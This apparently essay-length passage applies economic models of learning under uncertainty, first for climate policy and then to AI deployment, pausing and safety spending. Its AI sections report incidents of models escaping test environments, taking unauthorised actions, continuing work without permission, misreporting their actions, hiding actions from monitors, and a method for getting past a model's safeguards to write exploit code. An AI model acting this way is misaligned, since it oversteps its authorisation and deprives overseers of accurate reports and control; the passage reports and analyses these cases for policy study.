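As in Epstein's model of saving, learning makes people better off on average later, which is a reason to consume more now, and a stronger one for people who are more risk averse. But learning also makes their future welfare depend on what they learn, which leads prudent people to consume less now. Gollier and his co-authors proved that learning lowers consumption today only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion.

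This condition is enough to determine whether learning raises or lowers consumption if the risk is small, if x has only two possible values, or if 1/A is linear in wealth. For any v for which 1/A is not linear in wealth, learning raises consumption under some combinations of risk and news and lowers it under others.

The most common utility function in economics is w^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where w is wealth and γ is relative risk aversion. It gives absolute risk aversion A = γ/w and absolute prudence P = (γ + 1)/w, so prudence is more than twice risk aversion only if γ is below 1. With logarithmic utility, where γ equals 1, learning has no effect unless irreversibility constrains later choices. With exponential utility, prudence equals risk aversion, so learning raises consumption.

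In Gollier and colleagues' numerical example, w is 100 plus consumption net of damage, δ is 0.9, and x is 1.15 or 0.8 with equal odds. Suppose news will move the chance of the higher value to either 30 or 70 percent. Solving the example then gives these levels of first-period consumption:

| γ | No learning | Learning, removal possible | Learning, removal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
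| 1 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

The article gives about 4 instead of 2.3 in the first row, but the direction is the same. When γ is 0.5, learning cuts consumption by more than three quarters even though people can remove the product later. When γ is 2, learning raises consumption by 38 percent if people can remove the product later, but by only about 7 percent if they can't.

Econometric estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, and explaining why shares earn so much more than safe bonds would take a value of around 30. If γ is above 1, this mechanism favours less abatement today. Gollier and his colleagues suggested that logarithmic utility might explain why Nordhaus, and Manne and Richels, found little effect of learning. Logarithmic utility can't explain the small effects that Webster, and Karp and Zhang, found, because their planners are risk-neutral.

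A planner may also want to avoid regret, the gap between a policy's outcome and what the best policy would have achieved. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, looked for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across 100 model structures. That policy ended net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy with the best average result. Neither calculation includes anticipated learning, so the difference comes from trying to avoid regret.

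### Emissions as an experiment

If planners learn from how the climate responds to emissions, they may want to change emissions in order to learn more. van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, apply this to a sceptic who doesn't know whether people cause global warming at all. In their model, warming in a period is

α + βc + noise

where c is emissions. Either people cause the warming, in which case α is zero, or it is natural and β is zero. At one level of emissions, both explanations predict the same warming, so the temperature reveals nothing. Van Wijnbergen and Willems assume that current emissions are at that level, because otherwise the sceptic would have less reason for doubt. If the noise is equally likely to be anywhere between −ε and ε, the chance of learning the truth is

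|α − βc| / (2ε)

up to a maximum of 1, where α and β take the values they have when they are not zero. A large rise in emissions is as informative as an equally large cut.

Suppose there is one unit of fossil fuel left, the odds that people cause warming are even, β is 5 and ε is 0.9. The gain from emissions is their logarithm, and the harm is proportional to total emissions over all periods. A sceptic who never learns emits 0.40. A sceptic who takes into account the information that emissions produce cuts them to 0.24, which gives a 43 percent chance of learning the truth. Raising emissions to about 0.50 is also better than leaving them at 0.40, but not as good as the cut. A planner who is certain that people cause warming would emit 0.20. Van Wijnbergen and Willems show that a sceptic should sometimes emit even less than such a planner.

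The cut is better in their model because fuel is limited, although they say it is because emissions are irreversible. If the sceptic learns that people cause warming, she emits 0.20 in the last period whatever she emitted before, so she never wants to remove carbon. If she learns that warming is natural, she burns all the remaining fuel, and higher emissions earlier would have left her less to burn. *Carbon prices for the next hundred years* (Gerlagh and Liski, 2018) puts no limit on total fuel use, because coal deposits contain more carbon than the atmosphere can absorb. Without the limit, the cut would lose this advantage.

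Van Wijnbergen and Willems also find that passive learning lowers emissions. To get this result, they treat the chance of learning as fixed, although it is zero at current emissions in their own formula. The sceptic would therefore have to learn from something other than the temperature record.

An experiment of this kind is slow. By one estimate, scientists need about 15 years of data to attribute a change in temperature to emissions. Acid rain in Norway is a precedent. The cause was in dispute when sulphur emissions were cut, and the water became less acidic several years later.

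### Paying for better measurements

Governments can also buy information without changing emissions. Hwang, Tol and Hofkes, in *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, gave the planner in a version of Nordhaus's DICE model a budget for weather stations, ships and buoys. The planner wants to know the climate sensitivity, which is

1.2 / (1 − f)

where f is the combined strength of the climate's feedbacks. She starts with a normal distribution for f, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13. At the mean, the sensitivity is 3.4 °C, but two standard deviations higher it is over 13 °C. Each year she compares the temperature with her prediction and revises f. Better instruments reduce the measurement error but not the natural variation in temperature.

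She spends about $340 billion in the first year, compared with actual spending of about $450 million. This figure depends heavily on the measurement error at which she is assumed to stop. A threshold ten times stricter raises the spending to $3.4 trillion. The time needed to halve her uncertainty relative to the average estimate falls only from 51 years to 45.

The table gives the best carbon tax for 2015 in dollars per tonne of carbon. The second damage function, by the economist Martin Weitzman, rises much more steeply at high temperatures.

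| Damage function | No learning | Learning from the existing network | Learning with extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus's | 39.0 | 37.6 | 35.8 |
| Weitzman's | 201.2 | 56.4 | 43.2 |

Under the model's abatement cost formula, these taxes imply that learning lowers abatement by about 2 percent with the existing network and 4 percent with extra measurements if damages follow Nordhaus. With Weitzman's damages, the reductions are about 49 and 56 percent, respectively. A planner who will never learn has to insure indefinitely against a very high sensitivity, while one who learns can expect to rule it out or respond to it. The fall in abatement is also consistent with the prudence condition, because γ is 2 in this model.

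But these reductions in taxes are partly a response to good news, so they are not pure learning effects. The model starts in 2005, and the true sensitivity is 3 °C in all 1,000 simulations behind the averages. By 2015, the planner who learns has seen ten years of temperatures from a fairly mild climate, so her beliefs differ from those of the planner who doesn't. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the true value exaggerates the effect of learning. Even learning from the existing network is not fully passive, because the signal gets stronger as the world warms and so depends on past emissions.

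In *Solving decision problems with endogenous uncertainty and conditional information revelation* (Herrala, Ekholm and Oliveira, 2023), the climate sensitivity and the steepness of damages are partly revealed in 2050 instead of 2070 if research succeeds. The best strategy is to fund all the research on offer. Earlier knowledge makes the abatement chosen for 2050 vary more with the findings, but the study doesn't compare abatement in 2030 with and without the prospect of learning.

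### Gradual learning about rare, severe outcomes

Planners can rule out extreme sensitivities long before they know the exact value, because an ordinary temperature record is strong evidence against them. Hwang and colleagues' starting beliefs give about a 26 percent chance that the sensitivity is above 4.5 °C and a 4 percent chance that it is above 10 °C. In simulations where the true value is 3 °C, learning from the existing network lowers these chances to 16 and 0.9 percent by 2055, so the chance of the more extreme sensitivity falls much faster proportionally.

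Gerlagh and Liski report that Kelly and Tan (2015) also found some aspects of learning to be faster when extreme outcomes are relatively likely, and that Jensen and Traeger (2013) found no significant effect of slow learning on current policy. Fast learning about extremes matters most when the planner would otherwise abate mainly to guard against them, as with Weitzman's damages.

*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, a graduate text (Scheidegger, May 2026), summarises 2023 work by Friedl and colleagues on the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from one more tonne of emissions. If the true climate sensitivity is moderate, learning roughly halves this cost, but if the sensitivity is very high, learning hardly changes it. Scheidegger concludes that waiting to learn loses much of its value once the planner suspects an extreme sensitivity.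 Whether uncertainty is a reason to abate more therefore depends on whether the planner can resolve it and whether it involves irreversible, extreme risks.

That conclusion is about policy after the planner has seen some evidence. Comparing policies by true climate sensitivity mixes the effect of expecting to learn with the effect of what the planner has already learned or believed at the start. The result also depends on fast learning. In Friedl and colleagues' model, the variance of the planner's beliefs falls by about 90% in ten years. Hwang and colleagues' planner takes about half a century to halve her relative uncertainty, and Scheidegger cites older studies in which learning takes decades to centuries.

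Planners can also learn from the absence of a disaster. In Gerlagh and Liski's model, nobody knows whether warming can trigger a disaster, meaning a lasting economic loss. At temperatures too low to trigger one, the planner learns nothing from its absence, and the carbon price grows faster than the economy. At higher temperatures, each period without a disaster makes the planner more optimistic, and the price grows more slowly than the economy. With the beliefs and losses they chose, the price grows at roughly the economy's rate for a century. These results describe how the price changes over time and don't show how much expecting to learn changes today's price.

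### Thresholds

If there is a threshold, each tonne emitted today reduces what people can safely emit later, which links the two periods much more strongly than a slight rise in marginal damage does. Suppose a country again gains 10e − ½e² from emissions in each of two periods, without discounting, and suffers a loss only if its total emissions exceed a threshold, which is equally likely to be 8 or 16 units. If the loss is 60, a planner who will never learn the threshold risks the loss and emits 8 in each period. If the loss is 100, she avoids the risk and emits 4 in each. A planner who will learn the threshold after the first period emits 6 at first in both cases, then 2 if the threshold is 8 and 10 if it is 16. Learning therefore doubles first-period abatement, from 2 to 4, when the loss is 60, and lowers it by a third, from 6 to 4, when the loss is 100. For learning to have these effects,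 the information must arrive before the country crosses the threshold. Knowing the climate sensitivity is also worth far more when warming must stay below a limit. Hwang and colleagues cite estimates of about $10 billion without a limit and $800 billion with a limit of 2.5 °C.

### Abatement that takes time to build

Learning matters more when expanding abatement quickly costs extra, as it does when countries must replace power stations and heating systems. In the earlier example, where the harm was $20 or $60 a tonne, both planners cut 40 million tonnes in the first period. Suppose now that expanding abatement in the second period has an additional cost, which starts at zero and rises by $1 a tonne with every million tonnes added. The planner who never learns still cuts 40 million tonnes in both periods, since she never needs to expand. The planner who will learn cuts 44 million tonnes in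 the first period, 10 percent more, because starting higher will make expansion cheaper if the harm turns out to be $60.

If shrinking the programme carries the same additional cost as expanding it, she goes back to 40 million tonnes, because she would want a smaller programme after good news just as much as she would want a larger one after bad news. If expanding has no additional cost but shrinking is impossible, she starts with only 33 million tonnes. Slow investment links the periods in every case, but the direction of the learning effect depends on whether the programme is harder to expand or to shrink.

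### How the studies compare

In the table, "lower" and "higher" describe today's abatement when learning is anticipated, relative to when it isn't. "Something else" marks results that don't measure this difference.

| Study | What the planner learns | How she learns it | Irreversibilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolstad (1996, numerical model) | Damage from warming | With time | Emissions and abatement equipment | Lower if equipment is sunk; irreversible emissions add nothing |
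| Ulph and Ulph (1997) | Severity of damage | With time | Emissions | Lower for most parameter values, usually slightly |
| Pindyck (1998) | Current damage per tonne | Continuously, with time | Policy costs | Lower: the government waits instead of ending all emissions |
| Webster (2000) | Climate sensitivity, ocean mixing and damage | All at once | Some fossil-fuel equipment | Zero in the main case; about 0.2 percent change in the policy setting on fitted curves |
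| Karp and Zhang (2001, 2006) | How steeply damage rises | From damage each decade | None | Lower by 2 percent (2001) or 16 to 20 percent (2006, probably too high) |
| Gollier and colleagues | Harm per unit | From one message | With and without irreversible emissions | Higher or lower, depending on prudence and risk aversion; no climate estimate |
| van Wijnbergen and Willems | Whether people cause warming | From the response to emissions | Emissions and limited fuel | Higher; no climate estimate |
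| Hwang and colleagues | Climate sensitivity | From temperatures, with or without extra measurements | Emissions | Lower by 2 to 4 percent, or about half with steep damages; includes news already received |
| Friedl and colleagues, as summarised by Scheidegger | Climate sensitivity | From temperatures | Long-lived carbon | Something else: social cost of carbon by true sensitivity |
| Fisher and Narain (2003) | Damage from warming | Before the second period | Abatement equipment and long-lasting gases | Something else: effects of irreversibility on investment |
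| Gerlagh and Liski | Whether warming can trigger a lasting loss | From its absence so far | The loss itself | Something else: growth of the carbon price |
| Herrala and colleagues | Climate sensitivity and steepness of damage | From paid research | None studied | Something else: best research and later abatement |
| Rennels and colleagues | Nothing | No learning | None studied | Something else: effect of avoiding regret |

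## Which AI safety and deployment choices can be undone

The climate results depend on what a planner can still change after learning more. Companies that develop advanced AI face a similar decision. Releasing a more capable system brings benefits now but may cause harm later. Safety work costs money now, and nobody knows how hard it will be to make such systems safe.

| Climate | AI | Weakest point of the match |
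|---|---|---|
| Emissions | Deployment of more capable AI | Developers can withdraw some systems, and harm can begin before release |
| Abatement | Safety investment | A developer can deploy more and spend more on safety at the same time |
| Climate sensitivity | Difficulty of making advanced AI safe | The difficulty may differ from one model to the next |
| Carbon already in the air | Published models, knowledge that has spread, past harm | A single release can matter more than all earlier ones |

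These pairings are an inference from the structure of the climate models, and none of them fits exactly. In the two-period climate example, a single number described both emissions and abatement. An AI developer makes separate choices about withholding a model, which is like burning less coal, and doing safety research, which is more like inventing a better scrubber. One of these choices may be much easier to undo than the other.

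Climate sensitivity is also the same for every tonne of carbon, whereas the difficulty of making AI safe seems to vary between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, as its most aligned to date, meaning the one most likely to behave as intended. When OpenAI tested whether models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results may be right, because the tests measured different behaviour, but a planner would find it hard to combine them into a single estimate of how difficult it is to make AI safe.

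### Withdrawing a hosted model

Many of the strongest AI models run only on computers the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can end access at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to do this in June 2026.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cyber defence partners. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Some approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after 26 June. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on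 Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026), and customers regained access the next day.

The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the filter stops the method in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

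Switching off a model prevents new uses but does not reverse old ones. A customer who had found a vulnerability with Fable 5 on 10 June would still have known about it on 13 June. Other models also remained available, and according to Anthropic, every model it tested could write the same exploit, including its own less capable Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous, but if its tests were sound, the suspension did almost nothing to reduce the risk that prompted it.

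Releasing even a hosted model can't be fully undone. Withdrawing it stops rivals from collecting more of its outputs, but they keep what they have already learned. Chinese developers, for example, can train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and adopt methods that American companies have already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not learn from American companies in these ways.

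### Published weights and past harm

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone can then run a copy without the developer's filters, and the developer can't recall the copies. The closest equivalent in the climate models is emissions that can't later be removed from the atmosphere.

Chinese companies publish most of their best models for download. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that China's best models, published or not, score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. The lag for downloadable models alone may differ, but the figure suggests that a government may have only months in which withdrawing a hosted model would keep a new capability out of general use.

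Suppose an American hosted model gains a dangerous ability in January, and a downloadable model matches it in August. If researchers discover the danger in April, a government can still order the hosted model withdrawn and try to stop others from publishing an equivalent. If they discover it in September, anyone who wants the ability can already get it from the downloadable model.

Publishing a given set of weights is also an all-or-nothing choice, like building the dam, whereas a country can cut its emissions slightly. Epstein's result for all-or-nothing choices therefore seems to fit publication better than emissions. If a developer should keep the weights private when it expects to learn nothing more, the prospect of learning doesn't change that decision. Applying the result to publication is an inference, and it holds only if keeping the weights private preserves the choice and the developer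 can learn about the danger without publishing. The first condition fails if someone else is about to publish a similar model.

The harm that published weights can do may shrink over time. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, that could let attackers run their own code on affected systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that updated versions of Brotli have since been released. As defenders repair such flaws, a model that can find them becomes less useful to an attacker. This decline resembles the natural decay of a pollutant, but it depends on people installing the repairs, and many other kinds of harm have no such remedy.

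Deciding not to deploy a model doesn't bring the AI equivalent of emissions down to zero, because some harm occurs before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the AI Security Institute (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

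How much harm a developer can prevent in these cases depends on how fast it reacts. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to train offline reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and Mint reports that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had stated that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a most-serious-category alert was false. If this alert was in that category, the stop took much longer than OpenAI had intended.

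### Shelved releases and paused training

A developer that finds a problem before release can withhold the model. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission or misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had not quite met the company's standard for staying within its authorisation (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Mint, OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one less likely to take unauthorised actions.

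OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than if the earlier version had launched in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) lists the new model's advantages as better documents, greater efficiency and stronger results on professional work. The launch shows that the delay was temporary, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI had solved the problem of unauthorised actions.

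OpenAI also stopped and restarted training twice. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It paused its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, while some smaller experiments remained on hold. The second pause followed the September incident and lasted 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic paused some of its work after its summer incidents and had resumed most of it by 1 September.

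The developers could restart but could not recover the lost weeks. OpenAI said its summer security work brought great cost and delays to its research. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before it resumed, so at least part of what it learned came from its decision to pause and investigate.

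### When rivals continue

A company can end its own pause, but the pause may still have permanent effects if a competitor uses the time to move ahead. The competitor might publish a model that the first company would have withheld, and the first company could not undo that release by resuming training. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a related argument about countries in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. He writes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, or those projects will overtake them.

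The pauses so far have been short by that standard. If China is six and a half months behind and did not slow down, an 11-day halt to all American progress would use up about 6 percent of the lead, and a six-week halt about a fifth. The actual losses were probably smaller, because only one company stopped at a time and it continued much of its other work.

ChinaTalk argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would too, because they would have less to follow. If American companies held each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the American lead might hardly change. Limits on computing power would shrink the lead more, though less than people might expect, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If each step took ten times as much,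 a company that gave up half its computing power would fall back by less than a third of a step.

These estimates are for policies that nobody has tried. Holding back finished models also doesn't prevent harm during training, since the company continues to build them. And the argument about following doesn't cover competition between American companies. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as fighting for the same business customers, and their products are close enough that a few weeks might change which is ahead. Axios noted in August and September that neither company was stopping altogether.

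Competition may also prevent pauses that would be reversible. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, suggests that the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and got no clear answer. Qian thinks the obstacle is partly psychological, because Americans treat many kinds of Chinese success as signs that China is winning, including some that matter little to the most advanced AI. Governments and companies in a race may never use any freedom they have to correct later, whereas the planner in the climate models always does.

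### What safety spending leaves behind

The abatement plant in the earlier example was worthless if warming proved harmless. Safety spending would likewise be wasted if advanced AI turned out to be easy to make safe and the spending had no other use. Most of the measures OpenAI and Anthropic took in 2026 don't fit that description well.

Monitoring is a running cost. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it monitors. The company can't recover computing time it has already used, but it could reduce the monitoring as soon as it learned that less was enough. This resembles the climate planner's option of running existing power stations less, which she preferred to building a plant when she expected to learn.

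Staff who are moved to safety work can also be moved back. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by moving people from other teams. It moved more staff in the autumn, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), which summarises an essay by Amodei. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety, monitoring and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. If safety proved easy, they could return to their old work. The company would lose the product work they would have done in the meantime, and any expertise that is useful only for problems that turned out not to exist.

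Security work keeps much of its value even if AI systems prove easy to align, because it protects against human attackers. UA.News reports that Anthropic repaired more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. Knowledge of how to test a model or detect misuse may also apply to later systems.

Durable tools can still fail, however. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found an exploit that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs. A new type of model may also make old tools obsolete. For instance, OpenAI's monitors examine a model's written reasoning where it is available, and would lose that evidence if future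 models reasoned in a form people couldn't read.

Delay is the largest irrecoverable loss in these cases, but money spent on capabilities can be irrecoverable too. OpenAI had already paid to develop GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to release it. Some of that work may have contributed to GPT-6.2, but otherwise the shelved model is like the coal-fired power station that becomes worthless before it wears out. A developer that expects bad news about safety therefore has a reason to postpone its most expensive training runs, just as the planner postponed the coal station.

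Anthropic's autumn decision to delay pretraining its next flagship model had this effect, although Amodei gave a different reason. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher safety standard before starting. Smaller research projects continued, and he said that the company would extend the delay if progress was not good enough by January.

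### Lead time

Waiting to invest in safety makes sense only if a developer can still get what it needs after bad news arrives. The 2026 repairs were quick. Anthropic had its new classifier within 18 days, and OpenAI strengthened its training environments enough to restart its largest run about six weeks after the Hugging Face incident. Both were engineering responses to faults that people had already found and largely knew how to fix.

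Changing a model's underlying behaviour takes longer. OpenAI attributed Astra's improved alignment to several long-running lines of research, including changes to pretraining. Pretraining comes first, so a developer that finds a problem near the end of training can change it only by going back to that stage or waiting for the next model. GPT-6.1's problems suggest that even a successful method may need more work when a developer tries to make its models more persistent.

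Some safety problems may need years of research. Suppose one takes three years to solve, and the warning about it comes only one year before companies would build the system that needs the solution. Then either the research must start two years before the warning, or the companies must postpone the system by two years. But a company with a lead of about six months over its competitors could not count on pausing alone for that long.

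Safety research differs from the sunk abatement plant because a company can shrink a research programme quickly by moving its staff elsewhere, but can't quickly acquire knowledge that takes years to produce. In the earlier climate example where abatement was costly to expand but not to shrink, expecting to learn made the planner abate more at the start. The comparison is an inference from a few cases, and it applies to research with long lead times, not to filters or security repairs that a company can produce in weeks.

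AI systems that do safety research could shorten those lead times. With enough computing power, a developer might then respond to a warning by running thousands of automated researchers instead of spending years training people. OpenAI expects models to drive most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. In its September exercise, an early example, agents found flaws that staff had missed, and the company repaired them within an 11-day pause.

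Finding security flaws is unusually well suited to automation, because people can check whether an escape works by trying it. A claim that a future, more capable model will behave well is harder to check. Some experiments also require training a new model, which takes time however many automated researchers are available.

The warning may also concern the systems meant to do the research, which is a more awkward problem. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its own actions, a serious fault in a research assistant. During the September pause, OpenAI suspended both training and internal use of its frontier models. A developer could still use older models it trusted more, but they would probably be less capable researchers. If the developer had postponed safety research because it expected AI to do the work quickly, it might have to choose between slower progress and relying on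 systems it had just found reason to doubt.

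## Whether expected learning changes decisions about AI

A developer who doubts whether a new AI system is safe can deploy it now or hold it back until she knows more. She also has a separate decision about whether to pay for safety work. For both decisions, we can compare the best choice with and without expected learning, as in the climate case.

### Deploying now or holding back

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying a system brings a benefit of 10 in the first period and 30 in a longer second period. There is a one-in-ten chance that the system is unsafe. If it is, deploying it at any time causes harm H, which withdrawing it later does not undo. The developer counts the whole harm as her own loss.

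A developer who will never learn whether the system is safe values deploying now at 40 − 0.1H. Deploying only in the second period would be worth 10 less, so she has no reason to wait. She deploys now if H is below 400, and never deploys if it is higher.

A developer who will learn the truth after the first period can hold the system back and deploy it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27. Deploying now is worth 40 − 0.1H, so she deploys now only if H is below 130. If H is between 130 and 400, the prospect of learning changes the first decision from deploying to holding back. Both developers deploy now if H is below 130, and neither does if H is above 400.

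Now suppose that withdrawal works. An unsafe system does a tenth of the harm H if people use it in the first period, and the other nine tenths only if they use it in the second. Deploying now brings a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 0.01H, so both developers deploy if H is below 1,000.

Their second decisions can still be very different. With H at 500, the developer who never learns withdraws the system after the first period, because further use would bring 30 in benefits and 45 in expected harm. The developer who learns has a 90 percent chance of finding that she can continue. The information is worth 27 to her but doesn't affect her first decision. Webster's proposition predicts this, since deploying now doesn't change the costs or benefits of deploying later.

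Expected learning does change decisions in the irreversible version. Once the decision-maker has deployed an unsafe system, the harm can't be undone, and finding out that the system was unsafe no longer helps her.

### Adding a safety programme

Suppose the irreversible version, with H at 200, also includes a safety programme that costs c. The developer has to start it now for the system to be safe by the second period, and it doesn't protect anyone if she deploys in the first.

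| Choice now | Value without learning | Value with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 20 | 20 |
| Hold back, no programme | 10 | 27 |
| Hold back, start the programme | 30 − c | 30 − c |

If the programme costs 2, both developers hold the system back and start the programme, so learning doesn't change either decision. At a cost of 5, both hold back, but only the developer who never learns starts the programme. At a cost of 15, neither starts it. The developer who never learns deploys now, while the other holds back.

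The prospect of learning lowers the most a developer would pay for the programme from 10 to 3. If the developer will learn, the programme is useful only when the news is bad, in which case it preserves a benefit of 30. Bad news has a one-in-ten chance, so the programme's expected value is 3.

In the two-period climate example, opposing forces could cancel because they acted on a single choice, but the developer makes two. At a cost of 5, expecting to learn reduces her safety spending without changing when she deploys. At 15, she delays deployment and spends the same amount on safety. The delay at 15 doesn't make up for the missing safety work at 5.

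The result at a cost of 2 depends on lead time. If the developer could start the programme after bad news and still finish before the second period, waiting would be worth 27 + 0.1 × (30 − c), which is 29.8 when c = 2, compared with 28 for starting now. She would then postpone the programme at any positive cost.

Expecting to learn can also raise safety spending. Suppose a different programme makes withdrawal effective, limiting the harm from an unsafe system to 20 if the developer withdraws it after the first period. A developer who never learns would pay nothing for this programme, because she would never find out that the system was unsafe. A developer who learns can now deploy at once and withdraw the system if it proves unsafe. This option is worth 10 − 2 + 27 = 35, against 27 for holding back, so she would pay up to 8 for the programme. She also deploys earlier than she would without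 it.

*Radical Optionality* makes a similar case for governments. It argues that building the capacity now to govern AI is justified for both optimists and pessimists. In the example, that capacity has value only if somebody expects to learn of the danger in time to use it.

### When to spend money on safety

Work on the timing of safety spending addresses a slightly different question, how much of a limited budget to spend early. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) described considerations on both sides, including nearsightedness and serial depth. Nearsightedness, the difficulty of seeing far ahead what work will be needed, favours waiting. Serial depth, meaning that some work consists of steps that must be done in order, favours an early start. Ord recommended more early work on choosing a direction, improving the field's abilities and helping it grow.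 He didn't compare people who will learn with people who won't.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time and so is most valuable if advanced AI is still far off. But if people put off all such work until they know they have the time, they lose some of the time it needs.

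*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models the same problem numerically. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of what people can. In the model, a single funder spends money on technical research and on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again.

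Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders, who were spending at most 3 percent of their capital a year, should spend at least 5 percent and in some cases up to 35 percent. The best rate depends on how hard it is to make AGI safe, which their model takes as a fixed input. As safety goes from easy to hard, the best average rate for the 2020s rises from about 25 percent to 35 percent if the median arrival date for AGI is 2030, but falls from about 15 percent to 5 percent if it is 2050.

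News about difficulty could therefore raise or lower later budgets. The model doesn't show how expecting such news should change today's budget, because its funder never learns anything about difficulty.

She may learn about timing, however. In some runs, she learns from a "fire alarm" exactly when AGI will arrive, shortly before it does, and then quickly spends part of her remaining money. An alarm six months ahead, with a tenth of the money spent after it, raised the value of the best plan by 36 percent. An alarm a year ahead, with a fifth spent after it, raised the value by 56 percent.

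The prospect of an alarm also increased spending before the alarm. One possible reason is that early spending makes late spending more effective. Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling the stock of influence makes each further unit of money buy about 1.2 times as much additional influence. A funder who expects a final burst of spending therefore has a reason to build influence beforehand.

This comparison is the model's closest measure of the effect of learning, but it changes two things at once. The funder with an alarm learns the date and can spend a large sum at the last minute, while the funder without one can do neither.

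The percentages are rough. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes for only five. Sam Bankman-Fried held slightly over half of the fortune behind the starting budget, and his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed weeks after the essay appeared. In the model, a funder with much less money saves more at first.

Cook and Corlouer also assumed that spending can't change when AGI arrives, so their funder has no deployment decision to make. The best-known economic model of AI adoption, by contrast, leaves out safety spending.

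### A disaster that may never come

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman model a society that can use an old technology or a new one in each sector of the economy. The new technology improves faster, but it may eventually cause a disaster, after which it does harm wherever people use it. In some sectors, people will be unable to switch back to the old technology.

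Society doesn't know whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it a little more optimistic, and this happens at the same rate however widely people use the technology. If the new technology suits all sectors equally, a planner should use it in a given sector when

Q_N − Q_O > pλη × [Q_O / (ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N / (ρ − g_N)]
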